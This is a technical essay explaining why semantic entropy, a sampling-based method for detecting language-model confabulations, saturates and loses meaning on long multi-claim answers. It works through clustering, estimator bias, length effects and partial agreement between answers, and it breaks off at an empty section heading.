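# Why semantic entropy over whole answers fails on long, multi-claim outputs

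## How semantic entropy groups sampled answers by meaning

Semantic entropy estimates a language model's uncertainty about a question. To compute it, one asks the model the same question several times, groups the answers that mean the same thing, and measures how widely the answers spread across the groups. This works well for short questions. If seven of ten answers to "What is the capital of Australia?" name Canberra and three name other cities, the score reflects that disagreement. The method fails for a request such as "Write a short biography of this chemist." Ten biographies will include different facts, so hardly any two will mean exactly the same thing. Nearly every one ends up in its own group, and the score is close to the maximum whether the facts are right or invented.

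Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) introduced semantic entropy in *Semantic Uncertainty* because an older method counted rewording as disagreement. A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or a piece of a word), and multiplying these gives the probability of a whole answer. The older method takes the entropy of these answer probabilities directly, treating each wording as a separate answer. Suppose a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. The entropy over these three strings is 0.94. Merging the two Paris answers lowers it to 0.33, which better reflects how little the answers disagree.

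### From samples to clusters

A sample is one answer drawn at random from the model for a given prompt, and n is the number of samples. Temperature is a setting that controls how much the samples vary. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) drew ten samples per question at temperature 1. They also drew one answer at temperature 0.1, close to the model's most probable output, and graded only that one as right or wrong. The semantic entropy score therefore applies to the question, and it is used to predict whether the low-temperature answer is wrong.

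Both papers use entailment to decide whether two samples mean the same thing. Text A entails text B if B must be true whenever A is true. The usual test for sameness is bidirectional entailment, where each text entails the other. "Marie Curie won two Nobel Prizes" entails "Marie Curie won a Nobel Prize", but not the other way round, so the two sentences differ in meaning. The test needs the question as context, because the word "Paris" on its own is not a statement and entails nothing. As an answer to "What is the capital of France?", it entails "The capital of France is Paris".

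These judgements come from a natural language inference (NLI) model, which labels a pair of texts as entailment, neutral or contradiction. Kuhn and colleagues used a version of DeBERTa-large, with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on labelled sentence pairs. They ran the model on each pair of answers in both directions and counted the answers as equivalent only if both results were "entailment". Farquhar and colleagues also tried general-purpose language models and chose GPT-3.5 for sentence-length answers because its results agreed well with human raters' judgements.

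The clustering algorithm is greedy, so it never moves a sample after placing it in a cluster. The first sample starts the first cluster. The algorithm then compares each later sample with the first member of each existing cluster. If the two texts entail each other, the sample joins that cluster. A sample that matches no cluster starts a new one.

Comparing a sample with only one member of each cluster saves computation. This relies on sameness of meaning being transitive: if A means the same as B, and B the same as C, then A means the same as C. An NLI model's judgements are not strictly transitive, though. The model sometimes classifies pairs as equivalent when they are not quite, so the clusters can depend on the order in which the samples are processed. Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge this, but report that it caused no noticeable problem on their data, where the groupings usually looked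 clear-cut. In the worst case, when no two samples match, the program has to compare all n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 45 pairs for ten samples.

The comparison is fairly reliable on short answers. Kuhn and colleagues hand-labelled 300 examples from each of their two datasets and found the test right 92.7% of the time on trivia questions and about 95% of the time on questions about a supplied passage. Accuracy fell to 61% at a temperature of 1.5, where many samples were nonsensical strings of words. *Anchor and Check* (2026) audited 200 pairs of answers that a small NLI model had merged and found 8% of the merges clearly wrong. Wrong merges like these lower the entropy, and it rises when answers with the same meaning are put in separate groups.

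### From clusters to a score

Write x for the prompt, s for an answer and c for a cluster. The probability of a meaning is the sum of the probabilities of all the answers that express it:

P(c | x) = Σ P(s | x), summed over the answers s in c

Semantic entropy is the entropy of that distribution:

SE(x) = − Σ P(c | x) log P(c | x), summed over the clusters c

Semantic entropy is zero when one meaning has all the probability, and it rises as the probability spreads across meanings. Nobody can list every meaning a model might produce, so Farquhar and colleagues sum over only the sampled answers and rescale the cluster probabilities to add up to one. They also average the log-probabilities of an answer's tokens instead of adding them, because the probability of an answer shrinks exponentially with its length. They say this correction has some empirical success but little theoretical justification.

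Discrete semantic entropy does without token probabilities altogether. It takes each cluster's probability to be its share of the samples, so that with n_c samples in cluster c the formula becomes:

DSE(x) = − Σ (n_c / n) log (n_c / n), summed over the clusters c

This version needs only the text of the answers, so it works with commercial models whose probabilities are hidden. Farquhar and colleagues found that it performs about as well as the full version.

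For example, ten answers to the question about Australia might arrive in this order: "Canberra", "It's Canberra", "Sydney", "The capital is Canberra", "Melbourne", "Canberra", "Sydney", and then three more wordings of Canberra. The first answer starts a cluster, and the second joins it. "Sydney" doesn't match "Canberra", so it starts a second cluster. "Melbourne" matches neither, so it starts a third. Every later answer joins one of these three clusters, and the program compares 11 pairs in total.

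| Cluster | Samples | Share p | −p log p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 7 | 0.7 | 0.25 |
| Sydney | 2 | 0.2 | 0.32 |
| Melbourne | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |
| Total | 10 | 1.0 | 0.80 |

With natural logarithms, the score is 0.80. If all ten answers were Canberra, the score would be 0, and if all ten had different meanings, it would be log 10, or about 2.30, the maximum for ten samples. Melbourne is a singleton, a cluster with only one sample, but it adds almost as much to the score as the seven Canberra answers together.

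Ten samples is a small number for estimating a distribution. In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) point out that the discrete formula is a plug-in estimator, meaning that it uses observed frequencies in place of true probabilities. Its estimates are too low on average because it ignores meanings that the sample missed. Under a simple model in which a few meanings are common and the rest increasingly rare, ten samples should miss at least one meaning whenever more than four are possible. The researchers compared ten-sample scores with the entropy from 100 samples for five models of up to 12 billion parameters. On HotpotQA, a set of questions with one right answer each, the mean squared error was between 0.09 and 0.68, depending on the model. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions with up to 15 acceptable answers,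 it was between 1.64 and 2.04. The estimate was much worse on the dataset that allowed more correct answers, even though responses were only a sentence long.

### Confabulations and repeated errors

Farquhar and colleagues set out to detect confabulations, which are claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, so that the answer changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, when asked about the target of the drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gives the correct mutation of the KRAS protein, G12C, and at other times gives G12D. When the sampled answers vary like this, the entropy rises.

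Semantic entropy cannot detect an error that a model repeats in every sample. If a common misconception in the training data leads a model to answer "Sydney" ten times out of ten when asked for Australia's capital, the entropy is 0, the same as for ten correct answers. Farquhar and colleagues exclude such errors from the method's scope, along with systematic reasoning failures and falsehoods that a model produces in pursuit of a reward.

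How much this matters in practice depends on how common each type of error is. The usual measure here is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen question the model answered wrongly has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen question it answered correctly. A perfect ranking gives an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Only the ranking counts, so giving every question the same uncertainty score, however high, also gives 0.5.

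Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured the two types of error separately. They drew 15 samples per question at temperature 0.5 and called an error self-consistent if every sample meant the same as the model's most probable answer. Across four models and two question sets, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied between samples, and 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones. The low figures are almost guaranteed, because the researchers selected errors on which the samples agree. The error counts are more informative. In the Qwen and Llama model families, larger models made markedly fewer varying errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about level or rose slightly. If that pattern holds, methods that look only for disagreement between samples will miss a growing share of errors as models get larger.

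The same weakness appears without such selection. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) tested four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. Semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.88. For one of the models, Qwen3 4B, a substantial fraction of the questions had an entropy near zero, and that group contained both correct and wrong answers, which no entropy threshold can separate.

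### The short answers behind the published results

Kuhn and colleagues tested the method on very short answers, often a single word or phrase. Using the 30-billion-parameter language model OPT, they obtained an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA, a set of conversational questions about a supplied passage. Their cluster counts help explain why the method worked. On TriviaQA, ten samples formed 1.89 clusters on average when the model's answer was correct and 3.89 when it was wrong. On CoQA, the averages were 1.27 and 1.77. Most samples therefore shared a cluster with at least one other. The number of clusters alone gave an AUROC of 0.79 on TriviaQA, but only 0.66 on CoQA.

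One reservation about Kuhn and colleagues' results is that they counted an answer as correct if it shared enough of its word sequence with a reference answer. This rule agreed with human graders on 96% of the TriviaQA answers checked and 89% of the CoQA answers, but it is much less reliable for somewhat longer answers. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) used a language model as judge instead, which changed semantic entropy's mean AUROC from 0.751 to 0.760 with one model and from 0.782 to 0.712 with another. Several rival methods lost far more. In the same experiments, simple statistics on answer length sometimes did as well as semantic entropy, which suggests that part of what these scores measure may have little to do with meaning.

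Farquhar and colleagues extended the method from phrases to sentence-length answers. They took 400 test questions from each of five datasets (trivia, general knowledge, biomedicine, Google queries and elementary mathematics) and gave them to six models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families. They withheld the passages that accompany some questions because the models made too few mistakes to study when given the passages. GPT-4 graded the answers. Across the 30 combinations of model and dataset, semantic entropy had a mean AUROC of 0.790, against 0.691 for entropy over word sequences. Asking the model whether its own answer was true gave 0.698, and a classifier trained on the model's internal states gave 0.687. Because the grading counted every wrong answer, including consistent errors, they regard the result as a lower bound on how well the method detects confabulations.

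The answers in that experiment averaged 96 characters, with a standard deviation of 70. They were short because the prompt told the model to reply "in a single brief but complete sentence". Such a sentence has room for little more than one proposition, so two independent samples have a fair chance of meaning the same thing.

Research since then has mostly stayed with short answers. In *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026) found that the strongest existing method had a mean AUROC of 0.68 across 18 model-dataset combinations, and they reached 0.76 by training a dedicated model to compare the answers. In *Embedding Semantic Entropy*, Raveendran, Baskarakurukkal and colleagues (2026) replaced the NLI model with distances between numerical representations of the answers, again for short factual questions and typically with ten samples.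 Their algorithm excludes the grouping in which all ten answers are separate, because their measure of cluster quality is meaningless in that case.

Farquhar and colleagues, who invented the method, write that the notion of equal meaning is "trickier to apply to longer passages", because two texts that each make many statements may agree on only some of them. For biographies in the same paper, they broke each paragraph into single claims and scored those instead of clustering whole paragraphs.

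## Why long answers end up in clusters of one

Two samples share a cluster only if each entails the other, so they have to agree on everything they state. This requirement is fairly easy to meet when an answer makes one claim, but each further claim is another chance for the samples to differ, and a single difference puts them in separate clusters.

### How fast exact matches disappear

Suppose an answer makes k claims, for example about a chemist's birthplace, doctoral supervisor and first academic post, and two samples agree on each claim with probability a, independently of the other claims. They then agree on all k claims with probability a^k. Ten samples form 45 pairs, so the expected number of matching pairs is 45 × a^k.

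If a = 0.9, two samples agree on any given claim 90% of the time. The expected number of matching pairs among ten samples is then about 15.7 for answers with 10 claims, 3.2 for 25 claims and 0.23 for 50. At 50 claims, most sets of ten samples contain no match.

The number of clusters also depends on how the samples differ when they disagree. The simplest assumption is that each claim has two possible versions. At an agreement rate of 0.9, the model then gives the more common version about 94.7% of the time and the other 5.3%, since 0.947² + 0.053² = 0.9. The table shows the results for ten samples under these assumptions if the test for sameness of meaning makes no mistakes. Entropies use natural logarithms and are in nats.

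| Claims (k) | Chance that two samples match | Expected matching pairs, out of 45 | Average number of clusters | Average discrete semantic entropy | True entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 40.5 | 1.4 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 15.7 | 4.7 | 1.19 | 2.07 |
| 25 | 0.07 | 3.2 | 8.1 | 1.98 | 5.17 |
| 50 | 0.005 | 0.23 | 9.8 | 2.27 | 10.33 |

When each of the ten samples forms its own cluster, every cluster has a share of 1/10, so discrete semantic entropy is at its maximum of log 10, about 2.303, whatever the answers contain. This state is called saturation. Under the table's assumptions, ten samples reach it about 16% of the time with 25 claims and 83% of the time with 50.

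The score is coarse near its maximum. With ten samples, one matching pair lowers it from 2.30 to 2.16 and a second lowers it to 2.03, with no possible values in between. Differences in score between long answers therefore depend on whether one or two pairs happened to match.

The length at which this happens depends heavily on a. The expected number of matching pairs falls below one at about 17 claims if a is 0.8, at 36 if it is 0.9, and at 379 if it is 0.99. A model with very stable answers could therefore write several pages before its samples saturate. In practice, a also has to cover the choice of which facts to include, which can vary even when the model knows all of them.

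Saturation also depends on the sampling settings. Farquhar and colleagues sampled at temperature 1 from at most the 50 most probable tokens at each step. Stricter settings would raise a and delay saturation, but they would also suppress the disagreement that the method relies on to detect confabulations.

### When claims depend on one another

The claims in a real answer are rarely independent. A language model generates each token based on the text it has already written, so a biography that names the wrong university will probably also name the wrong city. In the extreme case, a model confuses two chemists with the same name, and all 25 claims depend on which one it describes. If two samples describe the same chemist 90% of the time, they match 90% of the time at any length, and ten samples form at most two clusters.

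Most texts should fall somewhere between these extremes. If 25 claims form five groups of five that always change together, the chance of a match is 0.9^5, or 0.59, and the expected number of matching pairs is 26.6 instead of 3.2. The k in the formula is therefore best read as the number of things that vary separately, which may be much smaller than the number of sentences.

Agreement rates also differ from claim to claim. The chance of a full match is the product of the individual rates, so one very unstable claim can lower it as much as many slightly unstable ones. If 24 claims have an agreement rate of 0.99 and one has a rate of 0.1, two samples match about 7.9% of the time. If all 25 have a rate of 0.9, they match 7.2% of the time.

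*A statistically consistent measure of Semantic Variability using Language Models* (Liu, 2025) reports a simulation in which texts with several claims did not automatically end up in clusters of one. Liu wrote sentences listing the hobbies of an imaginary man called John and shuffled the order of the hobbies within each list. Each sentence made several claims, but every collection of 30 to 70 sentences used only two or three different lists. Language models then judged which sentences meant the same. With four of the six models Liu tried, the average error in the estimated entropy was never more than 0.08. The error stayed small because there were few distinct combinations of claims.

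The other two models did much worse. A Llama model recognised only 17% of the pairs that listed the same hobbies, and Ministral wrongly matched 77% of the pairs that listed different ones. GPT-3.5, one of the better models, recognised 87% of the true matches and wrongly matched 7% of the other pairs. Missed matches are another source of singletons, because they can push a set of samples towards saturation even when the samples agree.

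### One invented detail or twenty-five

Saturation hides the difference between a small error and a complete fabrication. Two models might each write ten biographies of the same chemist, with 25 claims in each. The first model repeats the same 24 correct facts every time but guesses the chemist's birthday. If it picks at random from 365 days, all ten dates will differ 88% of the time, which puts each biography in its own cluster. The second model invents all 25 claims afresh each time. When the first model's dates all differ, discrete semantic entropy is log 10 for both models, although 96% of the first model's claims are correct.

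This result requires the unstable claim to have many possible values. If the first model's ten biographies gave only two different dates, they would form at most two clusters, and the score could not exceed log 2, or 0.69. Long factual texts are full of details that can take many values, such as dates, quantities, page numbers and minor names.

Rescaling semantic entropy cannot help rank answers that all have the same score. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) divides semantic entropy by the logarithm of the number of samples, which puts scores from different sample sizes on a common scale from 0 to 1. A saturated set of samples, where each answer is in its own cluster, then always scores exactly 1, regardless of its size or what the answers contain.

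Token probabilities do not solve the problem either. Kuhn and colleagues estimate semantic entropy by averaging −log P(c | x) over the clusters. When each cluster holds one sample, the probability of the cluster is the probability of that one answer, and the estimate becomes:

SE(x) ≈ −(1/n) Σ log P(s | x), summed over the n samples s

When every answer is in its own cluster, semantic entropy reduces to the usual estimate of entropy over word sequences, the older measure that Kuhn and colleagues set out to improve on. A difference in wording then counts as much as a difference in fact. The score also grows with length. If the log-probabilities of the tokens average −0.5, an answer of 200 tokens has a log-probability of −100 and one of 400 tokens has −200. Dividing by length removes this growth, but the result measures the average unpredictability of a token, much of which comes from phrasing.

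Farquhar and colleagues' version behaves differently because it rescales the cluster probabilities to add up to one. When each cluster contains one answer, the result depends only on how unequal the answers' probabilities are. Suppose two contradictory answers of 400 tokens have log-probabilities of −200 and −210. The first is about 22,000 times as probable as the second, so it gets nearly all the weight, and the entropy is close to zero despite the contradiction. Farquhar and colleagues average the log-probabilities over tokens, which gives −0.500 and −0.525. The weights are then almost equal, and the entropy is again close to its maximum.

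Results on short answers also suggest that token probabilities add little. McCabe and colleagues estimated cluster probabilities both from token probabilities and by counting samples, using sentence-length answers from five models. On average, the two methods gave nearly identical distributions.

### Why the true entropy grows with length

The ceiling is a defect of the estimate. A separate problem would remain even if someone could measure the entropy of whole answers perfectly. By the chain rule of information theory, the entropy of a combination of claims is the entropy of the first claim, plus the entropy of the second given the first, and so on:

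H(C₁, …, C_k) = H(C₁) + H(C₂ | C₁) + … + H(C_k | C₁, …, C_{k−1})

If the claims in an answer are independent, the entropy over whole answers is the sum of the claims' separate entropies. Dependence between claims makes the total lower than that sum, but adding another claim never reduces the total.

In the two-version example, each claim has an entropy of about 0.21 nats, so an answer with 25 claims has 5.2 nats, the same as a choice among about 175 equally likely answers. An answer with 50 claims has 10.3 nats, equivalent to about 31,000 equally likely answers. If the more common version of each claim is the correct one, the model is right on 94.7% of its claims at both lengths, even though the entropy doubles.

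A perfect measurement could therefore rank answers in the wrong order. An answer with five claims, each right 72% of the time and otherwise always wrong in the same way, has a total entropy of 2.96 nats. The answer with 25 claims, each right almost 95% of the time, has 5.17 nats and would appear more uncertain.

A total entropy that grows with length reflects a real risk when a user needs a text without a single error, as with instructions for giving a drug. At 94.7% accuracy per claim, an answer with 25 independent claims is entirely correct only 26% of the time. Someone reading a biography more often wants to know what share of it is right, or which sentences to check, and the total entropy shows neither.

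The total also includes variety unrelated to error. McCabe and colleagues acknowledge that the measures they tested may be better understood as indicators of semantic diversity. Their test sets include 131 questions that ask for one short answer but accept several, such as naming a piece by Beethoven, who wrote several hundred. Ten correct answers to that question could easily form ten clusters of one. *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) uses semantic entropy to measure variety. It clusters ten candidate solutions at each step of a task and treats a wide spread as reflecting real conceptual differences.

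### What more samples and better estimators could repair

The highest possible entropy estimate grows only logarithmically with the number of samples, from 4.61 nats for 100 samples to 6.91 for 1,000. The answer with 25 claims has an entropy of 5.17 nats, which would take at least 175 samples to measure. If none of them matched, the program would have to compare 15,225 pairs. The answer with 50 claims would need about 31,000 samples. These sample counts are minimums because they only raise the highest possible estimate to the true value.

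A more modest aim is to draw enough samples to expect one matching pair. With a = 0.9, this takes 21 samples for an answer with 50 claims and 275 for an answer with 100. The number required doubles with about every 13 additional claims.

Liu's theoretical results lead to a similar conclusion. Liu proves that an entropy estimate based on clustering converges on the true value as the number of texts n increases, provided the number of clusters K does not grow too quickly. For texts drawn from a generator such as a language model, K has to grow more slowly than the square root of n; formally, K = o(n^(1/2−δ)) for some δ > 0. The clustering step alone would allow K to grow almost in proportion to n, but estimating the clusters' probabilities from a finite number of texts requires the stricter limit.

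In a saturated set, K equals n, so every new sample adds a cluster and the condition fails. The number of possible meanings for any one prompt is finite, so a large enough sample would eventually exceed it. But 25 claims with two versions each allow more than 33 million combinations. Most of these are very improbable, and the condition concerns growth rates, so it does not set a required sample size. Still, ten or a hundred samples are far too few for the proof to offer any assurance.

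Better estimators face a different limit, because a sample in which every answer forms its own cluster contains very little information about how many meanings exist. Ten samples would all differ in meaning about 80% of the time if the model chose among 200 equally likely meanings, and almost always if it chose among two billion. An observer who sees only ten singletons can conclude that there are probably many meanings, but has hardly any basis for choosing between 200 and two billion.

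The standard corrections fail at exactly this point. Many rely on an idea that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, which ecologists use to estimate how many species a survey has missed. The share of probability belonging to unseen categories is estimated as the share of observations that are singletons. In the Canberra example, with one singleton among ten samples, that share is 10%. McCabe and colleagues convert this into an estimate of the total number of meanings, where k is now the number of clusters and f₁ the number of singletons:

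Estimated number of meanings = kn / (n − f₁)

The Canberra example gives 3 × 10 / 9, or about 3.3. When all ten samples are singletons, the formula gives 100 / 0, which is undefined. The Chao–Shen estimator, a well-known correction to the entropy itself, also fails in this case. McCabe and Huang (2026) point out in *SENECA* that each term in its sum becomes 0 log 0 / 0.

McCabe and colleagues avoid the division by zero with a hybrid estimator. When every sample falls in its own cluster, it switches to a count derived from the entailment probabilities between pairs of answers. The hybrid works well where some samples still match. On the BioASQ questions, it reduced the mean squared error from 1.64–2.04 to 0.69–0.83.

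For saturated samples, it mostly replaces one ceiling with another, because the substitute count cannot exceed n. With ten singletons, the published formula gives an entropy between about 3.5 and 3.7 nats for any count from 2 to 10, while the true values in the examples above are 5.2 and 10.3. The substitute count can still differ between saturated sets, because it depends on how strongly the answers entail one another, and clustering discards those degrees of similarity.

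McCabe and Huang's own estimator, SENECA, finds an amount of unseen probability that is consistent with both the sample and an estimate of the number of categories. In simulations with ten observations and up to 50 categories, it had the lowest average error of the methods tested whenever there were more categories than observations. But it caps the number of unseen categories, at about 32 for ten observations. McCabe and Huang cite a theoretical result that ten observations allow consistent estimation of the number of categories only up to about 35. Long answers with many independent claims can have millions of categories. No entropy estimator is unbiased in general.

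Another option is to forbid saturation, as Raveendran and colleagues do. Their algorithm always puts at least two answers in the same cluster. If the ten answers all have different meanings, that merger is wrong, and the score is lower only because of the rule.

None of these repairs stops entropy from growing with length. Even a perfect estimator would return 5.2 nats for 25 claims and 10.3 for 50. Dividing the total by the number of claims would make the two answers comparable, but it would require counting the claims first, and the average would still not show which claims are unreliable.

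### Does length cause the extra clusters?

The calculations so far describe an idealised model. In *Beyond Semantic Entropy*, Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman (2025) counted clusters in real answers, using ten samples per question from Llama-3.1-8B on SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions. They found a rank correlation of 0.83 between answer length and the number of clusters, where 1 would mean that the number of clusters always rises with length. They also observe that recent models tend to write longer answers than earlier ones, and they propose a replacement score that accounts for how similar the clusters are to one another.

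The answers in that analysis were all shorter than 15 words, which leaves room for perhaps two or three claims. The result therefore shows only the beginning of the trend, and the collapse at 25 or 50 claims is inferred from the arithmetic. Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2025) write in *SeSE* that other research also focuses on short outputs, and that the resulting methods are often too coarse for paragraphs that mix true and false claims.

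Question difficulty could also explain the correlation. A hard question may lead a model to hedge and explain, which makes its answers longer, and to guess, which makes them more varied. Length and the number of clusters would then rise together without either causing the other. Nguyen and colleagues did not control for difficulty, so they cannot rule this out.

Some evidence does suggest that length itself has an effect. Hoche and colleagues paired correct answers of very different lengths, such as "It is Paris" and a full sentence naming the French capital, and found an average similarity of only 0.29, measured with an NLI model. Both answers in each pair were correct, so factual disagreement cannot explain the low score. At least part of the correlation could therefore come from how NLI models treat long and short texts.

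A direct test would change an answer's length and keep everything else the same. *U-Space* (2026) runs this kind of test on the reasoning that models write before they answer. It argues that comparing texts of similar length is still only observational, so it adds filler that should not affect the model's certainty. Several token-averaged scores moved towards the filler's typical value. The test left out semantic entropy, which requires new samples, because the answer had to stay fixed. Most of the short factual questions also produced a single cluster, which left little variation to study. One could test semantic entropy by asking a model the same questions with instructions to answer in one sentence, three sentences or a paragraph, and counting the clusters each time.

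If length distorts a score, one possible remedy is to remove its effect statistically. In *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025) fit a straight line that predicts uncertainty from length, and use each score's distance from that line as the corrected score. They tested this on translation, summarisation and school mathematics, using three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters.

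Removing the whole effect of length from uncertainty scores can discard useful evidence, because length sometimes predicts quality. Translation quality hardly changed with length, so the trend in the uncertainty scores was a distortion. On the mathematics problems, however, longer solutions were less often correct, probably because harder problems need more steps. For mathematics and summarisation, Vashurin and colleagues therefore put back the part of the trend that matched a trend in quality, which requires some examples with known quality.

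They measured the correction's benefit with the prediction-rejection ratio, which is 0 if a score orders outputs no better than chance and 1 if it orders them perfectly by quality. For entropy over word sequences, which is what Kuhn and colleagues' estimate becomes at saturation, the correction raised the ratio by 0.07 to 0.16 on translation, by 0.02 on summarisation and not at all on mathematics. For a score based on how much the samples' wording overlaps, which depended little on length to begin with, the gain was never more than 0.03.

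Vashurin and colleagues did not test semantic entropy, and their length correction could not fix a saturated score. All saturated answers have the same uncorrected score, log n. Subtracting a prediction based on length from this constant leaves a score that depends only on length, so an accurate answer and an invented one of equal length would still receive the same score.

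## Answers that agree in part

A single differing claim is enough to separate two long answers. An obvious remedy is to give credit for partial agreement, but this is hard to do without also crediting answers that contradict each other.

### Five ways two answers can relate

An answer can be treated as the set of claims it makes. If the claims are logically independent, answer A entails answer B exactly when A includes every claim in B, so the two entail each other only when their sets are identical. In the table below, a, b and c are separate claims, such as a chemist's birthplace, doctoral supervisor and first post. Claim b′ conflicts with b, for example by naming a different supervisor. The labels are the ones a perfect NLI model would give.

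| Relation | Answer A | Answer B | Label, A to B | Label, B to A | Strict verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | {a, b} | {a, b} | entailment | entailment | same |
| One contained in the other | {a} | {a, b} | neutral | entailment | different |
| Overlapping | {a, b} | {a, c} | neutral | neutral | different |
| Disjoint but compatible | {a} | {b} | neutral | neutral | different |
| Contradictory | {a, b} | {a, b′} | contradiction | contradiction | different |

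Bidirectional entailment labels four of these five relations "different", including both omission and contradiction. An answer that leaves out the supervisor can be entirely correct, but two answers that name different supervisors cannot both be correct.

The NLI model's labels separate the two cases, but clustering ignores the distinction. *Beyond Semantic Equivalence* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes one-way entailment and contradiction as two signals that semantic entropy discards. Even the full set of labels doesn't distinguish overlapping answers from disjoint ones, because two answers are neutral in both directions whether they share 24 claims out of 25 or none.

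Treating answers as sets of claims is a simplification. Claims also differ in precision. For example, "in 1926" entails "in the 1920s", although neither phrase contains the other. Whether two claims are compatible can also depend on the question. "Paris" and "Rome" are compatible as examples of European cities but not as answers to "What is the capital of France?"

Yotkova, Kastreva and colleagues (2026), in *How Correct Is Your Answer?*, sort answers into eight classes by comparing each with a reference answer. Three of the classes cover exact matches, paraphrases of the reference and plainly wrong answers. The other five describe finer differences:

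- A partial answer gives only some of the required information, such as two cities when the question asks for three.
- An overinclusive-valid answer is correct and adds further true information.
- An overinclusive-invalid answer is correct but adds something false.
- An alternative-correct answer differs from the reference and is still right, such as a different set of three European cities.
- A contradictory answer conflicts with the reference or with the premise of the question.

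Such answers are common even when a model is told to be brief. Yotkova and colleagues gave three models about 1,000 questions from educational multiple-choice tests and asked for concise answers without elaboration. Human annotators placed 827 of GPT-4o's answers in one of the four fully correct classes. Of these, 448 were either alternative-correct or overinclusive-valid, so more than half of the correct answers would fail a strict two-way test against the reference. These counts measure agreement with a reference, not between samples, but two samples can differ in the same ways.

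Some of these distinctions disappear when we compare samples with each other instead of with a reference. If answer B contains everything in answer A and more, then A is partial judged against B, and B is overinclusive judged against A. We can't tell from the comparison whether A left out something necessary or B added something superfluous. We also can't tell whether the addition is true, because overinclusive-valid and overinclusive-invalid answers both contain everything in the shorter answer.

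Checking entailment in both directions can still misrank answers that agree in part, even when a reference is available. Yotkova and colleagues built a score that puts 85% of the weight on whether the reference entails the answer and 15% on the reverse, with a neutral label worth 0.3 of an entailment. Even if every label were correct, a partial answer would score about 0.90 and an answer that adds valid information to the reference about 0.41, although they intended the fuller answer to rank higher. On their test set of mostly machine-written answers, the score ranked such pairs as intended only 16% of the time, where chance is 50%. Equal weights would give both answers the same score. Yotkova and colleagues suggest splitting answers into smaller units and testing each one.

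### Why a looser test breaks clustering

A more direct remedy is to accept entailment in one direction. *Addressing Uncertainty in LLMs to Enhance Reliability in Generative AI* (Kaur, Samplawski and colleagues, 2024) does this by taking the larger of the two entailment scores. In the paper's example, one answer to the question about France's capital is "Paris" and another adds a description of the city and its history. The long answer entails the short one, but the short one doesn't entail the long one, so a test that requires entailment in both directions separates them even though they agree on the capital.

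Suppose two answers count as equal if one entails the other and neither contradicts the other. This relation is not transitive. If A = {a}, B = {a, b} and C = {a, c}, then A matches both B and C, but B does not match C. The clusters therefore depend on the order in which the samples arrive.

This happens because greedy clustering compares each new sample only with the first member of each cluster. In the order A, B, C, sample A starts a cluster and both B and C match it, so there is one cluster and the entropy is 0. In the order B, C, A, sample C does not match B and starts its own cluster, and A then joins B. The two clusters have shares of 2/3 and 1/3, and the entropy is 0.64. The strict test puts each sample in its own cluster in every order, so the entropy is always log 3, or 1.10.

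The swings become larger with more samples. Suppose nine of ten samples each add a different detail to a common core, and the tenth states only the core. If the short answer comes first, all ten samples form one cluster and the entropy is 0. If it comes later, it joins the first long answer's cluster and the other eight long answers stay separate, giving nine clusters and an entropy of 2.16. The samples are independent draws from the same model, so their order is unrelated to how reliable the answer is.

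A looser test can also hide contradictions. Suppose the first sample gives the chemist's birthplace as Vienna, the second adds the year 1901, and the third adds 1907 instead. Both dated answers entail the vague one, and neither contradicts it. Greedy clustering therefore puts all three in one cluster, and the entropy is zero even though the two dates cannot both be right.

Linking every matching pair and treating each connected group as a cluster removes the dependence on order. *VISTA* (2026) and *HEDGE* (2025), two methods for models that answer questions about images, both do this with mutual entailment. *VISTA* instructs its judge to ignore differences in level of detail, which loosens the test in practice. Under such a test, the vague answer about Vienna links the two dates in every order, so they are always wrongly merged. *HEDGE* adds a filter against merging contradictory answers.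 A filter that only deleted links between contradictory pairs would not separate the dates, because the vague answer would still connect them.

Kaur and colleagues instead compare a new answer with every member of a cluster and average the scores, because relying on one member seemed to let irrelevant answers in. They compare this average with a score for opening a new cluster, which is 0.5 / (0.5 + the number of existing clusters). If one-way entailment counts as 1 and anything else as 0, the clusters still depend on the order of the answers. In the order A, B, C, the third answer averages 0.5 with the existing pair, above the 0.33 for a new cluster, so all three end up together. If A comes last, B and C are already in separate clusters.

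On short answers, the looser test helped slightly. Kaur and colleagues drew 20 samples per question from two models on CoQA and TriviaQA. They removed the most uncertain answers step by step and measured the average accuracy of the rest. With GPT-4 as the grader, their method beat semantic entropy by 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points, averaged over the two models.

The strict test also has transitivity problems, but they are much milder. Dong and colleagues found that an NLI model's entailment judgements on triples of sampled answers were transitive 97.0% of the time. The failures are errors by the NLI model, and a better model would make fewer of them. The looser rule is non-transitive by definition, so it would produce conflicting groupings even with a perfect NLI model.

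*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026), a survey of uncertainty methods, separates two families of methods by whether they need transitivity. Methods that form clusters need a relation between answers that is yes-or-no, symmetric and transitive. Methods that treat the answers as points in a graph don't need transitivity, and their links can have a direction or a strength.

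### Recording how the clusters relate

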